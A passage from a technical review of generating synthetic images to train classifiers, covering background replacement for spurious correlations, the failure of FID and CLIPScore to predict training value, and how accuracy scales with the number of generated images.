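Newer methods keep the real object and replace only its surroundings. One example is AGA, from *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (Rahat, Hossain and colleagues, 2024). A detector finds the object from the name of its broad class, such as "bird", and the Segment Anything model traces its outline. The language model Llama 2 is instructed to describe a setting without mentioning the object, and the diffusion model SDXL draws it. The program then flips, rotates or resizes the object and pastes it onto the new background.

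Rahat and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on ten ImageNet classes. Adding AGA's images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 86.8% to 94.6% on ordinary photos, from 81.4% to 85.3% on the new photos of ImageNet-V2, and from 27.8% to 50.1% on sketches. The baseline trained only on real images was probably undertrained, since ResNet-101 scored only 78.4% on ordinary photos, ten points below the much smaller ResNet-18. They kept the baseline's training settings when they added images, so the classifiers trained on more images probably also received more weight updates.

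Their comparison with other methods is also questionable. On the bird dataset CUB, AGA reached 73.16% and RandAugment 63.92%, but Dunlap and colleagues measured 72.89% for RandAugment on the same dataset. The figures for ALIA match the published ones exactly, which suggests that Rahat and colleagues did not rerun it.

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, targets the hardest case, in which no training image breaks the correlation. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

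1. A person marks the squares of a 16×16 grid that contain the bird, in 287 training images. This took a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these to find the bird in every training image.
3. The program cuts out each bird and fills the hole in the background with AOT-GAN, an inpainting GAN.
4. During training, the program randomly rotates, shifts and resizes the birds and pastes each one onto a random background. Half of the backgrounds come from landbird images and half from waterbird images.

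The table compares worst-group accuracies in percent. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever combination of bird and background has the highest loss, and DFR retrains only the classifier's last layer on a balanced set.

| Method | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| GroupDRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method, with full bird outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |
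| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |

AutoBackSwap worked almost as well without the exceptions, while the accuracy of methods that reweight existing images dropped sharply. Large pretrained models don't automatically solve the problem either. CLIP, with no training on the task, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background.

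The generator contributed little to AutoBackSwap's result. Filling the holes with scrambled background pixels or the average colour lowered the score by only about two points. Most of the gain therefore came from recombining real birds with real backgrounds. Such recombination is enough for Waterbirds, where the test set has new pairings of familiar birds and backgrounds, but it can't supply a kind of background missing from the source data.

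The developer still needs some counterexamples for tuning. Roder and Schweighofer chose their settings partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images that included the rare combinations. This is common practice. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on another Stable Diffusion method, several methods that train without background labels still rely on a balanced validation set.

If the training set does contain exceptions, generated backgrounds help much less. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used the inpainting model FLUX.1 Fill to give each Waterbirds image four new backgrounds. Training on these with GroupDRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for GroupDRO without generated images. They reached 92.5% by first training the network to represent the same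 bird similarly on different backgrounds. Their table lists 92.3% for DFR, which uses no generated images.

Other methods compete with image generation in the hardest case too. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% without exception for a method based on the internal structure of vision-language models.

### Letting the classifier's mistakes locate the cue

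Background swapping works only if the developer already suspects the background. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCGS, which uses the classifier's errors to find misleading cues. The method first trains an ordinary classifier and collects the training images it gets wrong. For a sample of these, a heat map shows which regions led to the wrong answer. Stable Diffusion keeps those regions and redraws everything else, with the correct label as the prompt. If a bed made the classifier mistake a dog for a cat, SCGS keeps the bed and generates another dog around it.

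Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds, and from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs in different surroundings. On celebrity portraits it rose from 45.6% to 69.6%, while average accuracy fell by three points. The heat maps helped, since editing the whole image instead gave a worst-group accuracy of only 73.5% on Waterbirds.

SCGS needs misclassified training images to start from. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, a classifier that relied on the background would misclassify almost none of the training images. The method also redraws the object, so the new image may not match its label if the generator draws that class poorly.

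### Generators can learn the same correlation

A generator trained only on the source data tends to reproduce the correlations in them. If every zero in the training set is red, Sauer and Geiger point out, an ordinary generator cannot make a green one. Reddy and colleagues tested how much this matters, using digits whose colours or textures matched the digit 95% of the time. The digits 0 to 4 were also always thin and 5 to 9 always thick. In the test set, all these attributes were independent. They also trained classifiers to recognise hair colour in celebrity portraits and tested them on blond men, who make up only about 4% of the men in the dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent:

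| Images added | Coloured digits | Digits and backgrounds coloured | Textured digits | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 43.3 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| From a conditional GAN | 41.9 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 71.0 |
| From CGN | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 69.3 |
| From CONIC | 65.6 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |

Images from the conditional GAN, which generates images of a requested class, lowered accuracy on all three sets of digits. CGN did far worse than in Sauer and Geiger's tests, where it reached 89.0% and 85.7% on similar two-coloured and textured digits. A likely reason is that stroke thickness is part of a digit's shape, so CGN has no separate network for varying it.

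CONIC, Reddy and colleagues' own method, learns to change one attribute by comparing two groups of images that share another. For example, it can learn to turn a red 9 into a red 7 from a few red digits that aren't sevens and many red sevens. It can then turn a green 9 into a green 7, which is rare in the training set. CONIC needs labels for each attribute and at least a few images that break the usual pairing of attributes.

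Generators such as Stable Diffusion depend less on the source data, but most ducks in web photos are also near water, so the generator may add a pond when the prompt mentions only a duck. AGA avoids this by generating the background separately.

### Cut-out edges as a new cue

Editing can also leave traces that become misleading cues. When Chang and colleagues removed an object, they filled its whole bounding box, because a bird-shaped patch would still reveal the bird.

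Their tiled images seem to have created a new cue anyway. Adding them barely changed accuracy on ordinary photos but lowered it by 12.2 points on same-class backgrounds. The test images with swapped backgrounds also contain tiled backgrounds, and the classifier had probably learned to treat tiling as a sign that the object was missing, so it made errors when the object was present.

Roder and Schweighofer found that AutoBackSwap lost little accuracy when the masks included a rim of the original background around the bird, but much more when the masks were too small and left parts of the bird in the background. They therefore use two masks, a tight one to cut out the bird and a wider one to clear the background.

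Waterbirds is a poor test of whether pasted edges do harm, because its test images are also cut-out birds pasted onto new backgrounds. AGA's gains on ordinary photos are somewhat reassuring, but they combine the effect of the edges with that of having more training images. A developer could check for harm from editing by pasting each object back onto its own filled-in background. If the classifier's accuracy on these images differs from its accuracy on the untouched photos, the editing is affecting the classifier.

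### Do implausible scenes hurt?

Random backgrounds produce implausible scenes, and Rahat and colleagues list mismatched subjects and settings as a weakness of AGA. Liu, Bader and Kim (2025), in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, tested whether such mismatches affect accuracy. They edited photos of pets, aircraft and cars to give them feasible or infeasible backgrounds, colours or textures. For example, they count a lake as a feasible background for a Yorkshire terrier, but not an oil rig. They fine-tuned CLIP on five edited images per real one, with the same number of weight updates in every run. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the three datasets for mixed training. The real-only baseline was 90.8%.

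| What the edit changed | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Colour | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Texture | 90.7 | 90.6 |

Infeasible backgrounds helped as much as feasible ones. Changing the object's colour or texture brought almost no benefit, probably because colour and texture can help identify a class. The differences between feasible and infeasible images were larger when models were trained only on synthetic images, with feasible backgrounds ahead by 1.8 points on aircraft and feasible textures ahead by 3.2 points on cars.

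On Waterbirds, infeasible backgrounds worked better than feasible ones. They raised accuracy over the real-only baseline by 8.8 points in mixed training, compared with 7.2 for feasible backgrounds, and by 6.7 points in synthetic-only training, compared with 0.9. This is probably because a feasible background for a waterbird usually contains water, which strengthens the misleading cue, while an infeasible one breaks it.

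## Why image quality scores do not predict training value

Classifiers trained on images of pets against implausible backgrounds performed as well as those trained on images with plausible backgrounds, so an image doesn't have to look believable to be useful. Images that look excellent can also train a classifier badly. This matters because researchers who build generators mostly measure how realistic the images are and how well they match their prompts.

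### The usual scores

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the most common score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It uses Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers called features. With μ for the mean of the features and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, the distance between real images (r) and generated ones (g) is

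$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and 0 means that the features of the real and generated images have the same mean and covariance. Heusel and colleagues calculated FID from 50,000 generated images and found that it rose steadily as they added noise, blur or black rectangles to photos. But image features may not follow a Gaussian distribution, and if they don't, their mean and covariance don't describe them completely.

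CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to judge captions written for photos, and researchers now also use it to compare generated images with their prompts. If v and c are the vectors that CLIP produces for the image and the text, then

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v, c),\, 0)$$

The cosine rarely exceeds about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1. A dataset's score is the average over its images, so a thousand copies of one good picture score as well as the picture itself.

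Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two separate measures, density for realism and coverage for variety. Each real image X_i has a neighbourhood B_i in feature space, a sphere that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. For N real images and M generated images Y_j,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i]$$

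Density is the average number of real images' neighbourhoods that a generated image falls into, divided by k. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. If both sets come from the same distribution, expected density is 1 and expected coverage is about 0.97 with the recommended 10,000 images of each kind and k = 5. Density can exceed 1 when generated images cluster where real ones are most tightly packed.

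Coverage is a fairly crude measure, because a single generated image can cover several real ones. In an artificial test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the generated samples became more varied.

### Two perfect pictures

Suppose that pictures of a bird species differ only in their setting, from open water (0) to dense reeds (9), and in how flawed they look. There are ten real photos, one at each setting from 0 to 9, all without flaws.

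Generator A makes flawless pictures, but only two of them, over and over, with settings of 1.63 and 7.37. Generator B makes ten different pictures, one for each real setting, all with a flaw of 0.7. With k = 1, every neighbourhood has a radius of 1, and the scores are:

| Generator | FID | Density | Coverage | Real photos recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two flawless pictures | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 of 10 |
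| B: ten flawed pictures | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 10 of 10 |

The last column is for a crude classifier that recognises the bird only if a photo lies within a distance of 1 of some training image. A has the better FID and density, and probably the better CLIPScore, but produces the worse classifier. Its FID is zero because its two settings lie one standard deviation on either side of the real mean, which reproduces the mean and covariance exactly. Two pictures could not match the mean and covariance of 2,048 features, so in practice FID does detect extreme repetition, but smaller losses of variety are easier to miss.

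### Scoring a generator by the classifier it trains

A more direct test is to train a classifier only on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. Several groups had done this with GANs by 2018. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied the test to larger generators in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every ImageNet training photo with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50, and found that FID did not predict its accuracy on real images.

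One generator was BigGAN-deep, the best GAN of the time. Its truncation setting limits the random numbers it starts from, and low values give cleaner but less varied images. Another was VQ-VAE-2, a type of variational autoencoder.

| Training images | FID | Accuracy on real photos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 2.47 | 73.09 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 5.11 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1 | 7.42 | 39.07 |
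| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 42.65 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2 | 28.67 | 40.98 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.83 |
| Real photos, compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.90 |

VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse FID than BigGAN-deep, but its images trained a much better classifier. Across the truncation settings, the correlation between FID and accuracy was 0.16, whereas a score that reliably predicted accuracy would have given a value near −1. The rebuilt photos looked almost identical to the originals, yet their FID was worse than BigGAN-deep's at a truncation of 1.

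Accuracy also showed where a generator failed. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photo in four classes: balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas.

This score has its own faults. A generator that only copied its training photos would score perfectly. The score also didn't predict the results when Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real ImageNet photos. Some of BigGAN-deep's least varied images raised top-5 accuracy (the share of photos with the right class among the top five guesses) by about 0.2 points, and VQ-VAE-2's images did worse than BigGAN-deep's. The real photos already supplied variety, so the quality of each added image probably mattered more.

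### Newer generators trained worse classifiers

Image generators score much better on the usual quality metrics than they did in 2019. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), recent ones have a lower FID than real validation photos, but they remain far from those photos when the distance is averaged over six feature spaces.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether this progress produced better training data. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with each of thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using the class name as the prompt and a guidance scale of 2. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's 100,000 images and tested it on real ImageNet photos of the same classes.

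They also trained an object detector and a segmentation network on images from five of the generators. A separate model, SAM3, drew the boxes and outlines for both the generated and the real images. The detection figures are average precision (AP), and the segmentation figures are mean intersection over union (mIoU). The column for generated photos gives the classifier's accuracy on new images from the generator that made its training images.

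| Training images | Real photos (%) | Generated images (%) | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 73.0 | – | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (February 2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (August 2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 (January 2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
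| Qwen-Image (August 2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 | 12.6 |

Images from the oldest model trained the best classifier, and images from the newest trained the worst. The decline was not perfectly steady, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL reached only 30.5% despite being older than version 3.0. Fast versions that generate an image in four steps did worse than the models they came from. For example, SDXL-Turbo's images gave 10.3%. Images from models that follow prompts more accurately, as measured by CLIPScore and the GenEval test, tended to train worse classifiers.

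Detection and segmentation followed the same trend, but they aren't independent confirmation, because both used the images already generated for classification.

### Lost texture and lost variety

To find out what was wrong with the images, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed different kinds of information from both the real and the generated ones, then trained and tested classifiers on what remained:

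- **Structure.** They converted every image to a depth map, which keeps shapes and layout but removes colour and texture.
- **Texture.** They used BagNet, a classifier that examines patches of 9×9 pixels and so cannot see the overall shape.
- **Frequency.** They filtered the images to keep either the low frequencies (smooth, broad changes in brightness) or the high frequencies (edges and fine detail).

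The gap between real and generated training images was much smaller for structure than for texture, and smaller for low frequencies than for high ones. Generated images therefore get an object's shape roughly right but its fine surface detail wrong, and people may not notice the error.

Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder that latent diffusion models use to compress images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real training photos through three such autoencoders, with no diffusion at all, and trained classifiers on the results. The accuracies on unaltered real photos, in percent, were:

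| Training photos | Full images | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through SDXL's | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through FLUX's | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

Compression alone lowered accuracy by 14 points on high frequencies but by only 2.5 points on full images, about a tenth of the gap between real photos and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also can't explain why newer models do worse. The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX did almost equal damage, but accuracy was 26 points lower with images generated by FLUX.1 [dev] than with those from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

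Loss of variety is a better explanation for the decline. When prompted with class names, many of the weaker generators had high density and low coverage, meaning that their images clustered in a small part of the range of real photos. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both, which suggests that their images fell outside the range of real photos. Newer models often centre the object against a blurred or plain background.

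Classifiers trained on real photos also recognised generated images fairly well, but those trained on generated images did poorly on real photos. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures reached 97.9% accuracy on new ones, so poor training doesn't explain its trouble with real photos. Its training pictures were too easy to classify, so it never had to learn the less typical views found in real photos.

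### How far the result reaches

The decline appeared when prompts contained only the class name. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-nano describe each real training photo in two or three sentences and used those captions as prompts. Coverage and accuracy on real photos rose considerably, especially for the models that had done badly. Qwen-Image was among the models that worked well with captions. Texture barely improved, which is further evidence that variety was the main problem.

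The newer models seem to depend on the prompt for variety that older ones produced by chance. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, the models that benefited most from captions also lost the most. Captions of real photos are an ideal case. A developer without photos of the target conditions has to invent the descriptions, which the study did not test. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) instead makes images from models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image more varied during generation, with little change in how well they match the text.

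All the classifiers in the main experiment trained only on synthetic images, and the test photos came from the same collection as the real training photos. The ranking could differ when training on a mix of real and synthetic images, as it did for Ravuri and Vinyals, or under new conditions. Stein and colleagues greatly improved the detection of camouflaged vehicles by using Qwen's editing model to alter real photos, which already supplied varied vehicles and scenes. The study also left out closed commercial models and used one guidance scale, which may not have suited every generator equally.

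### Measures that predict better

Human ratings do not reliably predict training value either. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) compared human ratings, FID and training results for aerial and satellite images. Images from one GAN had the worst FID and the worst ratings, yet adding them to real data raised the average F1 score of six segmentation networks from 76.5 to 77.6. People rated one of two other datasets as more realistic (3.42 out of 5, against 3.09), but it gave a lower F1 score (58.3, against 66.2).

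Coverage was a better predictor in Adamkiewicz and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy rose as coverage increased and density fell. Measuring coverage requires no training, only features from several thousand real and generated images. Fan and colleagues' recognizability and diversity measures take similarly little computation, but they left much of the difference in accuracy unexplained. Kua and Song's comparison of classifier errors on real and generated images was more informative about their generators, but it required trained classifiers.

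FID can still be useful when the training sets being compared are very similar. In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) generated 18 training sets for each of two detection benchmarks, COCO (everyday scenes) and VisDrone (views from drones). All came from FLUX.1 [dev] and followed the layouts of real images, so they differed mainly in appearance. Across these sets and one or two real sets included for comparison, the rank correlation between FID and the detector's mAP was 0.91 on COCO and 0.89 on VisDrone, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

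FID was less reliable when the content differed. A set of drone images narrowed to one dominant type of content was closer to the real images by FID than varied sets filmed elsewhere. Nam and colleagues assumed that the varied sets would train better detectors, but did not train any to check. Their own measure sorts images by the number and size of their objects, compares appearance within each group, and adds a penalty if the groups have different proportions in the real and generated sets. Its best versions reached correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, but each benchmark had a different best version, so a developer choosing in advance might do less well. The measure also needs real images from the target conditions, with boxes drawn by people or by an existing detector.

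Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, tested 16 measures by using each one to choose 8,012 training images from a pool of 275,472. They scored the resulting classifiers by F2, which penalises missed diagnoses more than false alarms. Choosing by FID gave 0.511, compared with 0.475 for random choice and 0.542 for real images. Only one of the 12 measures that rate images individually beat random choice.

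The averages don't show how much results differed between diagnoses. Choosing images by FID raised F2 from 0.548 to 0.680 for vascular lesions, but gave no measurable benefit for dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth. Kumarasinghe and colleagues then weighted the measures separately for each diagnosis. When they added the images chosen this way to real ones, F2 on new test images was 0.584 to 0.587, compared with 0.570 when they chose by FID. Setting the weights required training 193 classifiers, though only the last layer of each, and the modest gain did not carry over to a ResNet-50.

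A linear probe fits a simple classifier to features from a pretrained network, which takes less compute than training a full network. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (Desai and Narendra, 2026) reports correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between a probe's accuracy and the F1 score of fully trained networks. The correlation between Fréchet distance and F1 ranged from −0.96 to 0.52, depending on which network supplied the features. But these figures compare five different tasks, and an easy task would give high scores on both the probe and the full network. They therefore don't establish that a probe can identify the best of several generated sets for the same task.

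Training the intended model on the generated images and testing it on real ones is the most dependable check. Ravuri and Vinyals put the cost of training on all of ImageNet at about $15 for a ten-hour run, or $85 for a 45-minute run, at 2019 prices. Training on a mix of generated and real images needs a separate test, since their results changed when they added real photos.

For unseen conditions, finding real images to compare with is the harder problem. An excellent set of generated images of night streets would have a poor FID and low coverage against daytime photos from Cityscapes. Unlabelled real night photos would fix both comparisons, but testing accuracy also requires labels, which are slow to produce for night scenes.

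## How gains change as more images are generated

Training a model on one set of generated images shows how useful that set is, but not whether a set ten times larger would be worth generating. That depends on how quickly the benefit of extra images shrinks and whether adding more eventually makes the model worse.

### The power law

In many experiments, a model's loss on test images falls with the number of training images D roughly as

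$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Plotting log L against log D gives a straight line with slope −k, so a larger k means that extra images reduce the loss faster.

To cut the loss by 10%, a developer has to multiply the number of images by (1/0.9)^(1/k), which is about 1.7 at k = 0.2 and 8.2 at k = 0.05. The same factor applies to each further 10% cut. A developer who starts with a million images therefore needs about 2.9 million to make two such cuts at k = 0.2, and about 68 million at k = 0.05.

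### Training only on generated images

Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of 125,000 to 64 million generated images. Up to 4 million images, the loss on real ImageNet photos followed a power law, but with a smaller k than for real training photos. Careful choices of prompt and guidance scale raised k, but it stayed below the value for real photos. The table gives accuracy in percent on two other test sets, ImageNet-V2 (new photos) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions). A dash means there were not enough real photos.

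| Training images | Test set | 125,000 | 500,000 | 4 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photos | ImageNet-V2 | 36.3 | 55.7 | – | – |
| Bare names, guidance 7.5 | ImageNet-V2 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| Captions, guidance 2 | ImageNet-V2 | 22.5 | 36.7 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Real ImageNet photos | ImageNet-R | 14.6 | 27.3 | – | – |
| Captions, guidance 2 | ImageNet-R | 13.9 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
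| 80 templates, guidance 2 | ImageNet-R | 18.5 | 40.3 | 66.4 | 69.3 |

On new photos, training on 64 million generated images worked slightly less well than training on half a million real ones. On renditions, half a million images from the 80 templates did as well as a million real photos, and 4 million did far better. On sketches, 4 million template images gave 42.6%, compared with 31.2% for all 1.3 million real photos. Generating more images therefore helped most where the test differed most from the real training photos, although the templates named many of the styles in these two test sets.

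The curve flattens beyond 4 million images. Going from 4 million to 64 million caption images raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by only 2.3 points. Fan and colleagues suspected that their ViT-B classifier was too small to benefit from so many images. With the larger ViT-L, the curve stayed roughly straight up to 8 million, so the classifier's size explains at least part of the flattening. Training was also longer on larger sets, with three times as many weight updates at 4 million images as at 1 million, so some of the gain may come from the extra updates.

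### Concepts the generator cannot draw

Fan and colleagues also measured k for each ImageNet class. It was higher for classes whose generated images were easy to recognise. Variety within a class made almost no difference, perhaps because their measure of variety was too noisy for single classes. Some classes started with poor accuracy but improved quickly, a few faster than with real photos. Others started badly and hardly improved, because Stable Diffusion generated images of the wrong thing. Fan and colleagues consider these classes the main reason that generated images scale worse than real ones.

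A few such classes can flatten the whole curve. Suppose they account for a fifth of the initial loss and never improve, while the loss on all other classes falls with k = 0.2. Halving the total loss then takes 135 times as many images, rather than the 32 times it would otherwise take, and no number of images can reduce it by more than 80%. A target condition that the generator cannot produce would have the same effect.

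### More images for CLIP

To train CLIP, which learns from captions instead of class labels, Fan and colleagues generated an image from each of up to 371 million captions in the web collection LAION-400M. They trained CLIP on the generated images, the real ones, or both. In mixed training, they randomly chose either the real or the generated image for a caption at each step, so the mixed runs were no longer than the others. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy in percent on 15 classification datasets, with no further training.

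| Captions | Generated only | Real only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 4 million | 21.0 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| 16 million | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 |
| 128 million | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

Generated images helped most when real ones were scarce. At 371 million captions, training on both real and generated images gave a slightly higher average than training on real images alone, but did worse on nine of the 15 datasets.

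For CLIP, the loss on ImageNet followed a power law up to about 64 million captions, and the gap in k between generated and real images was smaller than for classifiers. This is probably because every new caption adds a new prompt, whereas reusing captions did harm in the experiment by Adamkiewicz and colleagues.

### Adding generated images to a full real dataset

A developer who already has many real photos needs to know how many generated ones to add. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Google's Imagen on ImageNet and added its images to the 1.2 million real photos. With one generated image per real one, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points across twelve combinations of classifier and input size. They then added more images for a ResNet-50, with these accuracies in percent:

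| Generated images per real one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at 256×256 pixels | 76.39 | 77.61 | 77.16 | 76.52 | 76.09 | 75.04 |
| Generated at 1024×1024 pixels | 76.39 | 78.12 | 77.48 | 76.75 | 76.34 | 73.70 |

The first 1.2 million generated images raised accuracy, but each further batch lowered it. At four generated images per real one, the classifier was no better than the real-only baseline. With 64×64-pixel images, however, accuracy kept rising up to nine generated images per real one. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small images contain less information, which leaves more room for improvement, and that the generator's biases matter more at higher resolution.

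Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, avoided this decline. They varied the prompts to a latent diffusion model and left the model itself unchanged. For ambiguous class names such as "crane", a language model listed the possible meanings and CLIP picked the one closest to the real photos of the class. The language model then wrote 600 descriptions per class, covering foreground, background, lighting and camera angle. Half of the generated images were in a photographic style, and the other half used the same descriptions in 60 art styles.

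They also kept the numbers of real and generated images in each training batch about equal, however many generated images there were in total. The ResNet classifiers used separate batch normalization for real and generated images. Batch normalization rescales a network's features using their average and spread in the current batch, or running averages of these values at test time. Keeping separate values for generated images stops them from distorting those used on real photos. With 2.4 million generated images, separate normalization raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.32% to 78.93%.

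Accuracy kept rising until there were six times as many generated images as real ones, then stayed about level. The table shows the gains over the real-only baseline in percentage points. The first column of results is in-domain and the other three are out-of-domain.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 7.55 | 5.77 |
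| ResNet-152 | 1.77 | 2.21 | 3.64 | 4.16 |
| DeiT-S | 2.35 | 2.95 | 13.80 | 11.75 |
| DeiT-L | 1.31 | 0.63 | 10.11 | 9.47 |

The large gains on sketches and renditions are probably due in large part to the art-style prompts, which covered the kind of change these tests measure. ImageNet-V2 is a better test of a change that no prompt described, and the gains there were about the same size as on ImageNet itself.

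Yu and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to fine-tuning, which they argue makes generated images too similar to ImageNet. Their experiments can't establish this, because Google had not released the fine-tuned Imagen, and Yu and colleagues changed the generator, the prompts and the training all at once. One of the training changes, balanced batches, is enough by itself to limit the weight of generated images to about half. When they raised that share to 70%, accuracy began to fall.

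Generated images also helped when real photos were scarce. With 100 real photos per class, adding 2.4 million generated images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.83% to 60.95%. With 500 per class, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 73.11%.

### When generated images alone pass the real set

Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained a generator on the 130,000 photos of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The generator received a list of numbers describing a real photo, computed by the pretrained vision network DINOv2, instead of a class name. A classifier trained on the same number of generated images scored 69.40%, compared with 77.26% for one trained on the real photos. With four times as many generated images, the score rose to 79.26%. Classifiers trained on images from a generator that received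 only the class name never scored above 68.5%.

More generated images can thus make up for lower quality, at least when each is generated from a description of a real photo. But the real photos with conventional augmentation did better still, at 81.58%, and adding generated images to the real ones gave at most 82.22%. Using DINOv2 also brought in knowledge from its own, much larger training set. All the tests used photos like those in the source data.

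### Generating only the useful images

Once a classifier recognises ordinary school buses, another ordinary school bus teaches it little. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, therefore generate images that the current classifier finds difficult. Their method, Deliberate Practice, works as follows:

1. Generate an initial set of images and train the classifier on it.
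2. When accuracy on real validation photos stops improving, generate a new batch that the classifier is unsure about.
3. Add the batch to the training set, resume training and repeat.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$$

which is highest when all classes seem equally likely. At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like, computes H for that estimate, and shifts the image in the direction that increases H. For school buses, this first produced odd colours and later unusual shapes and viewpoints.

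With equal numbers of training steps, 400,000 images matched the best result from 3 million ordinary ones, 7.5 times as many, on ImageNet-100. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 images beat 13 million, more than 20 times as many. A longer run with 9.1 million images reached 55.1%, slightly above the 54% that Fan and colleagues got from 64 million images with bare class names.

Selection did not remove the difference between generated and real images. Training on real photos gave 82.6% on ImageNet and 70.9% on ImageNet-V2, where Deliberate Practice scored 49.3%. On ImageNet-R, Deliberate Practice scored 57.2% and real photos 44.6%. The method also needs real labelled photos for validation, and the ImageNet experiment used 50,000. For unseen conditions, these photos would have to come from the source data, and the model's score on them might stop improving while it was still getting better at night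 or in fog.

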